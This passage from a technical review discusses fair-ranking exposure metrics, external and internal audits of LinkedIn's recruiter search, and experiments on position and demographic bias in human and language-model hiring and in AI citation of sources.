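Under those assumptions, every metric except skew reaches its best value at the same point and gets worse in the same direction on either side of it, so a company that improved its score on one would improve its score on the others. Simulations with groups of different sizes gave the same result. The metrics still differed for minorities, because only the pairwise metric gave total disadvantage the same score for a small group as for a large one. The others could miss a small group's total disadvantage, which fits Schumacher and colleagues' results for attention share and the prefix measures.

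Raj and Ekstrand found much less agreement on real systems. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, they scored four book recommendation algorithms, with female authors as the protected group. They also scored between 5 and 23 systems in each of three academic search tasks, with groups based on the economic development of authors' countries. They ranked the systems by each metric and measured how well the orders matched. The metrics often ordered the systems differently, and pairs of metrics that agreed on one dataset frequently disagreed on another.

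In that version, the two metrics that agreed most consistently were expected exposure loss and attention-weighted rank fairness with equal shares as the reference. In the slides for the same project's 2022 paper, they were the FA*IR score and attention-weighted rank fairness.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to the small number of algorithms. Four algorithms form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes the correlation by a third, on a scale from −1 to 1. But some of the disagreement is real, because some of these metrics compare exposure with relevance and others ignore relevance, so a system can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

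The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kuhlman and colleagues assume that the same group is favored from the top of the list to the bottom. In real lists, a group's share of the top k can be above its reference at some values of k and below it at others, and the weights then determine which group seems to be ahead.

### What to report with a score

A reader can't compare two scores without knowing how each auditor handled these choices. The table lists the details that a report needs.

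| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Formula for the weights, its parameter and any cut-off | "Geometric, 0.3" could mean a stopping probability of 0.3 or a patience of 0.3 |
| Length of the lists and each group's share of the list and the pool | The worst possible score changes with both |
| Reference share and its source | The same attention share can be above one reference and below another |
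| Source of the group labels, error rates for each group, and treatment of unlabelled people | Errors can hide a gap or create one |
| Attention shares, signed gaps and the formula for any summary score | A divergence doesn't show which group is behind |
| Number of lists, and how the auditor combined them | Gaps in opposite directions may cancel |
| Range of gaps from random shuffles of the same lists | Short lists and steep weights produce large gaps by chance |

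Dividing a gap by its standard deviation under random shuffling measures how strong the evidence of a disparity is, not how large the disparity is, so the scores aren't comparable across lists of different lengths. Under logarithmic weights, ranking all of group A above all of group B gives a gap of 2.0 standard deviations in a list of ten and 8.8 in a list of 500, although B loses less attention in the longer list.

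Scores for at least two plausible kinds of reader are more useful than one score to three decimal places. For the list of ten with all of A first, an auditor could report that B gets 35% of the attention from readers who go far down the list and 14% from readers who stop early. If the two scores put different groups ahead, the auditor can't say which group is ahead without finding out how people read the list.

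It is most useful to publish the sequence of groups in each list (A, A, B, A and so on) with the reference share, because anyone could then apply other weights, cut-offs or metrics without asking the auditor for more data. But if outsiders can also see a short list, its sequence would reveal the recorded group of each person in it. To protect privacy, the auditor could instead publish top-k shares averaged over many lists. If the lists all have the same length, these shares are enough to recalculate the average attention share under any set of weights.

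## What audits of real systems have found

Outsiders have rarely measured how a working ranking system divides attention between demographic groups. The best-documented case is LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, because both the company and an independent team have published results for it. Most other recent audits test language models on invented résumés, and nearly all of them count how often each group is selected instead of weighting candidates by their position in the ranking.

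### LinkedIn's own account

After a model scores the candidates, LinkedIn's tool balances its results by gender with a re-ranking program that Geyik and colleagues called DetGreedy. The program's target is the share of women and men among all the candidates who match a search, and it fills the list from the top. At each place, if a group is about to fall below its target, rounded down to a whole number of people, the program picks that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its target rounded up.

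In 2018, LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters and showed re-ranked lists to a random half of them. A search's results counted as representative if neither gender fell below its rounded-down target at any point in the list. This was true of 33% of searches without re-ranking and 95% with it. Average MinSkew over the first 100 places, the skew of the worse-off gender, went from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of that gender's expected share to about 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1%, and LinkedIn gave the new version to every recruiter. The published totals don't separate messages to women from messages to men.

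Because of this rounding, a group can get its full share of places but less than its share of attention. Suppose women are 20% of the candidates and the next-best woman always scores slightly lower than the next-best man. One-fifth of four places is less than one person, so DetGreedy doesn't have to include a woman until fifth place. It therefore ranks four men, then one woman, and repeats this pattern. Women hold exactly 20% of the first 25 places, so their skew is zero and LinkedIn's test counts the list as representative. Yet they get only 16.8% of the attention under logarithmic weights, and 8.7% under geometric weights with a stopping probability of 0.3.

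Ghosh and colleagues tested tools that guess race and gender, and found a similar pattern in a real ranking of company founders. Given accurate race and gender labels, another of LinkedIn's re-ranking programs equalised the groups' skew, but Black and Hispanic men still received somewhat less attention than the other groups.

### An independent audit of the same tool

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first independent audit of the tool. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. Forty searches used plain job titles, such as "civil engineer" or "pharmacist", and were limited to the New York area and the first 200 results. For the other 38, the researchers used a language model to turn job advertisements into detailed searches, then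 narrowed these until they could see every matching candidate. They repeated most searches on five consecutive days.

LinkedIn doesn't show recruiters a candidate's gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. They used US Social Security records of baby names and assigned each name the gender it was more often recorded with. They used two commercial services for names missing from those records, but 2.3% of candidates still had no label. Two of the researchers then labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photographs, and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time. The hand labels are also guesses, since nobody asked the candidates their gender.

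In nearly every detailed search, women held less than their share of the first 25 places, while men mostly held more. By about 75 places, or the third page of results, the plotted gaps had almost disappeared. In searches for plain job titles, the direction of the gap depended on the occupation. Women were scarce near the top for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, and men were for human resources managers and interior designers. Averaging over all these searches would cancel out some of those gaps.

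The average gap is also small, and it doesn't disappear as neatly as it seems to in the plots. In the detailed searches, women's share of the first 25 places was 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, and men's share was 1.1 points below theirs. Both groups can fall short because people without a label also take up places. The 3.5-point difference between them amounts to slightly less than one place in 25. Over the first 100 places, women were still 5.3 points short and men 2.2.

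Behzad and colleagues then tested whether the average MinSkew differed from LinkedIn's published −0.011. Using 328 lists from 72 searches, they estimated −0.360 for the first 25 places, −0.278 for 50, −0.247 for 75 and −0.213 for 100. All four are significantly below LinkedIn's figure (p < 0.001). A value of −0.360 means the worse-off gender had about 70% of its expected share, and −0.213 means about 81%.

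This is good evidence that the lists were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but weaker evidence of bias against women. MinSkew measures whichever group is behind, so a system with no gender bias would also score below zero. If women were 30% of a large pool and the order were random, the average MinSkew would be about −0.2 for the first 25 places and −0.1 for the first 100. Comparing each gender's skew with its skew in a random order gives better evidence of bias, and the extended version of the audit also reports this comparison.

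| Average skew | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | −0.253 | 0.012 | −0.104 | −0.046 |
| Detailed searches | −0.144 | 0.040 | −0.090 | 0.002 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.037 |

Random order gives negative average skews partly because skew is a logarithm, which falls further for a shortfall than it rises for an equal surplus. Half the expected share gives a skew of −0.69, while one and a half times the expected share gives only +0.41. Compared with random order, women did worse and men better in the first 25 places, especially in the job-title searches. By 100 places the differences were small. Results also varied a lot between searches. In the detailed searches, the standard deviation of women's skew over the first 25 places was 0.39, more than twice the size of the average.

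The researchers tested whether rounding could explain the gap, since the first three places can't be exactly 40% women. They subtracted the smallest skew possible at each cut-off, and the pattern stayed the same. They also found dips and peaks in the skew at places 25, 50 and 75, where LinkedIn's pages end. They suggest that LinkedIn may optimise its results at those cut-offs, but they couldn't check this from outside the company.

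### Turnover from day to day

A recruiter who repeats a search the next day may see different people. Behzad and colleagues measured this as churn, the fraction of a group's members in the first *k* places who are no longer there on a later day. In the detailed searches, 45% of the women in the first 25 places had left a day later, compared with 38% of the men. After four days, 71% of the women and 66% of the men had left.

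In a statistical model that controlled for differences between searches and for the number of days, the gap was 7.1 percentage points for the first 25 places and 3.7 points for the first 50. Both gaps were statistically significant, but those for the first 75 and 100 were not. The paper's main text gives about 7 points for both the first 25 and the first 50, which doesn't match the model's estimate for the first 50. An outside auditor can't tell whether someone left the list because an employer hired them or because LinkedIn reshuffled the results.

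Higher churn hurts the individual women who drop off the list, but it doesn't necessarily reduce women's exposure as a group. If other women take the same places, the group's attention share is unchanged and more women appear on the list over time. The gap in churn is therefore a separate finding from the gap in representation, and calculating the attention share for each day's list would not reveal it.

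### What the audit couldn't measure

The "exposure disparity metrics" in Behzad and colleagues' audit are top-k shares with no position weights. The audit calculates them at every cut-off up to 200 or 300 places, so its plots would reveal a list like the one with a woman in every fifth place. If a group's top-k share is below its reference at every cut-off, the plots also show that the group gets less attention than its reference, but not how much less. The published averages start at 25 places, and a reader with a stopping probability of 0.3 has almost certainly stopped before then.

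The order within the first page could matter more than the number of women on it. Under logarithmic weights, first place in a list of 25 gets 12.3% of the attention and last place gets 2.6%. Losing one place to the other group could reduce women's share of attention by 2.6 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on the place. Since the researchers recorded the full order, they could calculate the ordering gap for several kinds of reader without collecting more data.

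Limited access made the comparison with LinkedIn's own figures less direct. The auditors worked without LinkedIn's permission and used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that costs $170 a month. It covers only people within three steps of the account holder's network, by their estimate 4.5 million, and shows at most 2,000 different candidates a day. The auditors also skipped results that appeared only as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member". If LinkedIn balanced the list with those people included, leaving them out could unbalance it. The auditors reply that a recruiter with the same subscription couldn't view or contact those people either.

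Wrong gender labels could also explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures. Suppose LinkedIn balanced the first 100 places perfectly, women were 30% of a large pool, and 5% of the auditors' labels were wrong at random. The auditors would still measure an average MinSkew of about −0.04, which is below −0.011 but far from −0.213. Label errors can also hide skew. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) found in simulations that mistakes in inferred demographics can make skew look statistically insignificant when the true skew and the sample are both small.

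Race was harder to infer than gender. Automatic labels with four racial categories agreed with the researchers' own judgements only 65.5% of the time, so the researchers reduced the categories to White and everyone else, which raised agreement to 72%. They found no consistent pattern and considered MinSkew too unreliable to use for race. Race is also hard to measure at LinkedIn. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that only about 6% of the company's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. The paper's researchers tried to correct for self-selection among those members. Their corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately.

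The audit also can't explain why women rank lower on the first page. LinkedIn's relevance score combines how qualified a candidate seems with how likely they are to answer a recruiter, and outsiders can't see either part. The researchers wanted to create artificial profiles that differed only in gender, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered this. They ask LinkedIn to provide test profiles hidden from real recruiters and to say more about how it re-ranks results now. They know about DetGreedy from the 2019 paper, and LinkedIn may have changed the program since.

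LinkedIn's published standard has changed too. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company tested its "People Also Viewed" recommendations for predictive parity by gender, which requires that women and men with the same score be equally likely to succeed. A system can meet that standard and still rank most men above most women if the men's scores are slightly higher. The company also said it would explore audits by vetted outside experts.

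### Language models that rank résumés

Auditors of language models can create the artificial candidates that LinkedIn's checks ruled out. Most use a correspondence audit, a method from labour economics in which researchers send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. The candidates are equally qualified by design, so their relevance is not in dispute. However, the test shows how a model responds to invented candidates, not what happens in an employer's real lists.

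Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models on résumés without names. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and a gender. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, for a total of 4,100 résumés including the neutral ones. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the listed languages, and gender from hobbies and activities.

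In one test, each model chose between an altered résumé and its neutral original, once in each order to cancel any preference for the first one shown. When the models gave no explanation, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. The extra section alone changed the win rate by about 10 points, more than the difference between groups. In the other test, each model scored every résumé out of 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group had a résumé with the highest score for the job. On average, a group had one for only 30% of jobs, although equal treatment would have given every résumé the same score. The gap between the best and worst groups was about 6 points.

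In both tests, résumés did best when they suggested the candidate was a Chinese man, and tended to do worst when they suggested the candidate was Indian or Malay. The paper reports an average rank of 1.32 for Chinese men in the first test. This is their rank among the eight groups, not their place in a list of candidates. The ranks don't show the size of a group's lead, which can be very small.

Counting top scores also leaves out everyone below the top. Suppose a model ranks one job's 40 altered résumés by score, with one group in the first five places, a second in the next five and a third in the last five. The second and third groups both have a top-score rate of zero for that job. But logarithmic weights give the second group 14.4% of the attention and the third 8.5%, while geometric weights with a stopping probability of 0.3 give the second 14% and the third almost none.

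The table classifies several recent tests in the same way.

| Test | Design | What it measured | Disparity of order it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 18 models, 4,100 résumés, eight groups | Selection: win rate and top-score rate | Any difference below the top score |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | 24,024 Black–White and 48,048 male–female résumé pairs per model | Selection: yes or no to a call-back | All of it, since there is no list |
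| Castleman | Pairs of more and less qualified résumés, and equally qualified ones | Selection | Order among the people chosen |
| Jouanneau and colleagues | 669 freelancer profiles with gender-swapped twins, five languages | Top-k overlap and change in rank | Whether a change in rank happened near the top |
| Yashwant and colleagues | 100 résumés in ten versions, five jobs | Selection and average change in rank | Direction of the moves and where they happened |
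| *TalentCLEF at CLEF2026* | Job-title matching in English and Spanish | Weighted overlap between lists | Which group gained |

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asks each model whether it would call a candidate back and compares callback rates for paired résumés. With tens of thousands of pairs, it can detect small gaps. But a model that approved every candidate would show no gap, even if one group came first when an employer sorted the candidates by the model's scores.

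*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) tested whether models pick the better candidate, and many couldn't do so consistently. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one anyway, and they chose different groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised groups. These unequal rates are evidence of bias. A model that can't recognise the better résumé is also a poor source of the relevance scores that proportional exposure requires.

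Hiring tools often use embedding models for retrieval, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested such models for Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers. They used language models to write 4,019 profiles, then copied 669 of them, changing only words that mark gender, such as pronouns, adjective endings and job titles. The embedding models' sensitivity to gender differed in languages with grammatical gender, and models of similar size could differ markedly. Larger models weren't reliably fairer.

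The Malt dataset also includes 1.6 million relevance grades, so an auditor can check whether a model that treats twins alike is also good at finding suitable people. On a sample of 80 profile-project pairs, the grades agreed with human judgements about as well as the human judges agreed with each other. Jouanneau and colleagues leave exposure-weighted measures for future work.

Average change in rank accounts for order, but it treats moves of the same length alike wherever they occur in the list. Yashwant and colleagues found that changing a personal characteristic moved candidates by 4.3 to 5.3 places on average in a list of 100, while only 1.6% to 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the first ten. A drop from second place to seventh and a drop from 52nd to 57th both count as a change of five, but under logarithmic weights a candidate loses about 77 times as much attention in the first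 as in the second. Their measure also ignores direction, so a group that always moves down has the same score as one that always moves up by the same amount.

*TalentCLEF at CLEF2026* (2026), which describes a contest for systems that match job titles, uses rank-biased overlap to compare ranked lists. This measure calculates the fraction of items that two lists share in the first place, the first two places and so on, then averages the fractions with geometric weights that favour the top. In a test for gender bias, the score measures how similar the system's lists are but not which group lost places, so an auditor has to check that separately.

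Measures of group exposure are more common in tests of document search, such as the comparison of re-ranking models on Wikipedia articles, than in tests on résumés. Researchers did not calculate a group's attention share in any of the résumé tests in the table. They could often do so with their existing data, because a model's scores for every candidate can be used to rank them. Ties need care, since breaking them alphabetically could place one group above another even when their scores are identical.

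### How the test itself changes the result

The order in which a model reads candidates can affect its choice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites evidence that answer order influences models comparing two answers, and describes an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which order preferences and ties mattered about as much as demographics. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) likewise argues that the effects of a test's design can be about as large as demographic bias. If an auditor always shows the man's résumé first, a preference for the first résumé will look like a preference for men. Tan and colleagues avoided this by testing both orders.

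*Can AI Judge You?* reviews studies that changed the names on résumés or interview transcripts and found mixed results. One large experiment found higher scores for names associated with women and lower scores for names associated with Black men, despite comparable qualifications. A study of Indian interview transcripts that swapped names by gender, caste and region found no significant effect, but other studies found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often.

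Summarising the results is still a problem in large audits. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses an influential 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan. They had three language models rank 39,814 sets of 80 equally qualified candidates, which produced about nine million scores. The original report averaged its fairness measures by model or occupation. Average attention shares for each occupation would suit this design, because the candidates in every set are equally qualified.

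### Hiring software in use

Audits of hiring software in use are rarer and also focus on selection. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of more than 4 million applications from 3 million people to 156 employers, all of which used screening software from the same company, Pymetrics. More than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers were for positions where the software's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. With so many applications, chance affects the comparison of outcomes much less than it would with a few short lists. The study doesn't show whether recruiters saw some groups lower down among the people who passed.

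Even an organisation that uses ranking software may be unable to audit the order it produces. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines the employment service of Barcelona's city council, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and then draw up shortlists. The platform ranks results, but its maker didn't tell the council or the auditors how it matches candidates or weights signals. Staff can also apply filters, including age and gender, and an attention share calculated from the finished list would miss anyone a filter removed.

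### Reviews inside ranked lists of restaurants

Position can also affect whose opinions people read. On sites such as Yelp, a search returns a ranked list of restaurants, and each restaurant has its own ranked list of reviews. A review at the top of a restaurant's page gets little attention if few people reach that restaurant. *R-Fairness* (Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues, 2025) studies how the two rankings combine to give groups of reviewers more or less influence.

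For example, suppose a search returns two restaurants, each with two reviews by older people and two by younger people. Older reviewers come first on the higher-ranked restaurant's page, and younger reviewers come first on the other. If the same logarithmic weights apply to the restaurant ranking and the review rankings, the first restaurant gets 61% of the attention, and the top two reviews on each page get 64% of that page's attention. Multiplying these shares and adding them up by group gives older reviewers 53% of the total and younger reviewers 47%, although each group leads on one page. If the restaurants swapped ranks, younger reviewers would get 53%.

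Balzotti and colleagues first score a group on each restaurant's page. They divide the sum of its position weights by the largest sum it could have had if all its reviews came first. They prefer this to mean exposure because in long lists the averages of different groups become small and hard to tell apart. The score for the whole search is:

group score = (1 / *n*) × sum over restaurants *i* of *F*ᵢ / log₂(1 + *i*)

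Here *F*ᵢ is the group's score on the page of the restaurant in place *i*, and *n* is the number of restaurants with at least one review from the group. In the example, younger reviewers score 0.60 and older ones 0.68.

Dividing by *n* means a group can gain readers and still score lower. A group whose only review is at the top of the first restaurant's page scores 1. If it also has the top review for the second restaurant, its score falls to 0.82. The combined attention share would rise, so that share is a better measure of a group's total influence.

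Researchers applied their measures of exposure to Amazon and to a Yelp dataset of about 7 million reviews of 150,000 businesses. Some pages ranked groups of reviewers fairly, while others gave one group much more exposure. The treatment of groups also differed greatly between the two platforms. Within the same platform, the same groups received different exposure in different searches, even when those searches returned the same businesses.

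The ranking of reviews also depended heavily on how active the reviewers were, and the most active weren't necessarily demographically diverse. Part of a group's low exposure may therefore come from how often its members write. The researchers had to infer some reviewers' groups from their profiles and the text of their reviews. Inferred labels are less reliable than self-reported ones, particularly if the way people write also affects where their reviews rank.

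## Whether attention predicts who is chosen

Exposure metrics would be of little use to job candidates if attention had no effect on who gets an interview. The usual assumption behind them is that groups with equal visibility have equal chances. But the chance of making a shortlist is the product of two factors:

chance of selection = chance that the reader looks at the candidate × chance that the reader then picks them

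Position weights estimate only how much attention candidates get. If readers treat equally good candidates differently after looking at them, equal exposure will still leave a gap in selection. If readers go through the whole list, unequal exposure may do no harm. Researchers can test this by showing people the same candidates in different orders and recording whom they pick. LinkedIn's test on real recruiters could have measured the effect on selection, but the company didn't publish message counts by gender.

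### An experiment with three orders

*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, published by Fabris, Rus and colleagues in December 2025, reports such a test. They recruited 142 people in Europe through Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks. Each participant saw a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each of ten jobs and shortlisted one or three people from each list. The paper reports more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes, which must include cases where a candidate was not picked, since 142 people could make at most 4,260 picks.

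About half of the candidates were European and half were not, as their names signalled. Half of the non-Europeans had lived in Europe all their adult lives, and their profiles looked like those of Europeans except for their names. The other half were recent migrants who had foreign employers and universities and described their work in less common terms, such as "assembly operative" instead of "factory operative". The researchers designed the two groups to be equally qualified. Three crowdworkers then rated each profile from 1 to 5 without seeing names or organisations.

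One order sorted candidates by this fitness rating. The other two used the method behind Yang and Stoyanovich's lists of men and women. Candidates stayed in order of fitness within each group, but each place went to a European with a probability of 0.8 in one version and 0.2 in the other. Participants saw all three orders over their ten jobs.

Fabris and colleagues compared exposure with outcomes using two measures:

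exposure difference = (European exposure − non-European exposure) / (the sum of the two)

shortlisting difference = (European selection rate − non-European selection rate) / (the higher of the two)

The first equals the gap between the groups' attention shares, computed here with geometric weights. The second equals 1 minus the impact ratio when Europeans have the higher rate.

| Order of the list | Exposure | Shortlisting difference, all sessions | Shortlisting difference, strong position bias |
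|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Europeans | Europeans well ahead | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| By fitness | Nearly equal | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Favouring non-Europeans | Non-Europeans ahead by a similar amount | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two skewed orders had equal and opposite effects on exposure, but their effects on outcomes were not symmetrical. In sessions with strong position bias, the order favouring Europeans produced a difference of 0.41, or an impact ratio of about 0.59, while the reverse order only brought non-Europeans level with Europeans. In sessions with weak position bias, order hardly mattered. The differences were 0.04 and 0.00, which is within the range of chance, although both lists would still have scored as badly skewed on an exposure metric.

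The split between strong and weak position bias needs some care. Fabris and colleagues divided the sessions by how near the top people's picks were, so the same picks determined both the split and the outcomes. That probably inflates the 0.41, but it can't explain why the reverse order produced no matching advantage. (One sentence in the paper attaches the label "high position bias" to the sessions with lower-placed picks, apparently by mistake.)

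The researchers explain the asymmetry by attention discrimination, an idea from economics. Recruiters read closely only when they expect a candidate to be worth the effort, and they expect less of candidates with a foreign background or a low rank. The results also fit a simpler account, in which order affects both groups about equally but non-Europeans start behind. With strong position bias, switching from the fitness order to the one favouring Europeans raised the difference by 0.22, and switching to the other lowered it by 0.17. Over all sessions, the two changes were 0.10 and 0.11. If this account is right, exposure predicts fairly well how outcomes change when the order changes, but it doesn't measure the initial gap.

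Recent migrants account for nearly all of that gap. They made the shortlist 12% of the time, compared with 18% for long-term residents with foreign names and 17% for Europeans, so a foreign name alone did no measurable harm in this experiment. The average for non-Europeans was about 15%, which is 12% lower than the European rate.

The migrants' result may have causes other than prejudice. Raters who saw no names or organisations rated migrants 3.04 on average, against 3.28 for long-term residents, apparently because of the unusual wording. Migrants therefore tended to rank lower within their own group, whichever order the participant saw. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of wording, place and foreign employers.

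### What makes readers rely on the order

A reader who ignored the order of equally good candidates would pick from the bottom half of the list 50% of the time. Participants did so 31% of the time when candidates were similar and 18% when their fitness varied widely. The 18% figure overstates position bias, because the better candidates in those lists tended to be higher up.

The page layout gives a cleaner comparison. Participants made 22% of their picks from the bottom half of the list when they had to click to open full profiles, and 27% when all profiles were already open. Longer lists and shorter shortlists each moved picks towards the top by about 3 percentage points. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no detectable difference.

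Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 recruiters do a short version of the task and interviewed them. Most read from the top down, and some used the first strong candidate as a benchmark for the rest. Four said that neither the order nor a candidate's background would affect them. But when the researchers showed the group the two skewed lists, five stressed how much a high place matters, since recruiters have little time. The recruiters' doubts about foreign candidates concerned language, local regulations and the cost of relocation. A foreign employer on a résumé probably raises these doubts more strongly than a foreign name does. Most recruiters also wrongly guessed that years of experience or the number of matching skills determined the order, which might lead them to stop reading too early.

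The 142 participants in the main experiment were crowdworkers, many of whom may never have hired anyone. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Earlier studies found professional recruiters read further down a list than ordinary searchers, which would weaken the effect of order. But recruiters also have to satisfy an employer, and the researchers expect concerns about "cultural fit" to work against foreign candidates. The 12 recruiters had taken a course on algorithmic hiring, so they may have been unusually alert to bias. The profiles were simplified, and the two skewed orders were cruder than real fairness-aware rankings, which also try to preserve quality.

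### Earlier evidence that a fairer order helps

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked 1,079 crowdworkers to choose four of ten candidates, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving furniture, staffing an event and shopping. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and the researchers replaced the names. Every list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order or an order produced by DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking program, which was given a target of 42% women.

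Averaged over the three jobs, women received 16% of first picks under TaskRabbit's order, 23% under the random order and 28% under DetGreedy. Their share of all four picks varied less, at 27%, 30% and 31% respectively. Ranking women higher moved them up participants' preferences more than it added women to the shortlist.

DetGreedy put the women in second, fourth and sixth place in every list, so their attention share was always 31% under logarithmic weights. The table shows the change from TaskRabbit's order to DetGreedy's for each of the three lists.

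| List | Women's attention share | Women's share of first picks | Women's share of all four picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men have completed far more jobs | 23% → 31% | 5% → 14% | 18% → 22% |
| A woman has completed the most jobs | 21% → 31% | 36% → 56% | 46% → 47% |
| Almost nobody has completed a job | 20% → 31% | 5% → 14% | 18% → 24% |

More exposure went with more first picks in all three lists, so the attention share predicted the direction of the change. It did not predict the level, because with women in exactly the same places, they received 14% of first picks in two lists and 56% in the third. In the third list, women held 30% of the places under TaskRabbit's order but already had 46% of all picks, and DetGreedy added almost nothing.

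Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders, so that three men had the three women's profiles. Under DetGreedy, the three men received 31% of the picks for moving jobs, against 29% for the three women. For the other two jobs, the women were 4 to 5 points ahead. These differences are much smaller than those between lists, so the profiles mattered more than gender. But a profile can reflect earlier rankings, because people who rank low get fewer jobs and then have fewer completed jobs to show the next customer. An experiment with a single round of choices can't measure this effect.

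Participants could see all ten candidates on one page, and the instructions told them that a computer had ranked the candidates using full résumés they couldn't see. They may therefore have treated the order mainly as a hint about quality. Position weights based on what people look at don't account for that effect.

### When a language model does the choosing

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He ran each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, which produced 30,690 usable decisions. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time and the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time. The preference for the first CV was statistically significant in 21 models, and the remaining one preferred the second.

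In a list of two, logarithmic weights give the first place 61% of the attention, which is close to Rozado's average. This resemblance doesn't hold in other cases. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested three small models on résumés and, for comparison, on paint colours in *Fragile Preferences*. The models tended to pick the first of two strong options but the second of two weak ones. With three weaker options, two of the models favoured the middle one.

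Position also mattered more than gender in these tests. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, nearly as often as in same-gender pairs (93.6%).

Some of this could be harmless tie-breaking between equally good options. To check, Yin and colleagues raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, and counted how often each option won over many repetitions. In one pair, the model preferred one résumé, picking it 1.5 times as often as the other, yet at the lowest temperature the order decided the winner. Shuffling the candidates would give each group an equal number of turns in the favoured place, but a better candidate could still lose because of their position.

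These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Position bias also depends on a model's design. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports severe position bias in a model trained directly on lists of 15 résumés. The letter that labelled each résumé also affected the results. Changing how the model encodes position and how the résumés interact inside it greatly reduced the problem.

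A language model processes every résumé in its input, so if each position's weight is the chance that the reader looks at it, all the weights would be equal. The ordering gap would then always be zero, even if the order determines who is chosen.

The weight of a place is informative only if it is the chance that the model picks a candidate there when all the candidates are equally good. An auditor can estimate this by running the same list in many orders. But the estimated weights would apply only to one model, one prompt and, if Yin and colleagues are right, one level of candidate quality. They might also increase further down the list, which would break the rule that a group behind at every cut-off is behind under any weights. An auditor who can rerun the model freely may do better to count whom it picks instead of using weights.

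### Sources behind a generated answer

Search engines and chatbots increasingly retrieve documents and have a language model write an answer that cites a few of them. The model reads the documents and then a person reads the answer, so exposure needs a separate definition for each reader.

In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved documents. They give every retrieved document an exposure of 1, because the model processes them all. A group's exposure is then the average number of its documents among the ten retrieved. They separately measure how much each document improves the answer and whether the answer draws on it.

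Dehghan and McDonald tested this on Wikipedia articles grouped by popularity, age and similar attributes, not by demographics. In some tests, the groups with more exposure also got more accurate answers to questions about them. In others, the correlation was strongly negative. They attribute this to room for improvement, since a group the model knew little about gained a lot from a few documents.

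*Towards FairRAG*, by contrast, weights retrieved documents by position, so the same list could score differently in the two papers. Which approach is right depends on the model. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave two small models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order so that every source appeared in every position. OpenAI's model cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Google's model cited it 57% to 59% of the time in every position, so equal weights fit that model well. Logarithmic weights would overstate the drop even for OpenAI's model, because they give the last position 32% of the first position's weight, while the model cited the last source 72% as often as the first.

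When Chen and Koudas ran their questions with OpenAI's search tool switched on, the model cited 43.8% of the pages its search had ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. This drop is much steeper than the one in the shuffled test, so most of it probably reflects how well the pages fit the question. An auditor who used these citation rates as position weights would be mistaking relevance for attention, as can happen with click logs.

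The slope also differs between products. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded what ChatGPT's website retrieved and cited for 80 questions, asked 20 times each. Pages beyond fifteenth place still had citation rates of 24% in one version and 19% in a later one. Part of the difference arises because Jiang and colleagues include supporting pages attached to a cited source in their count. They found that more than 40% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. One answer is therefore a single sample from a changing set of pages, as with a randomised ranking.

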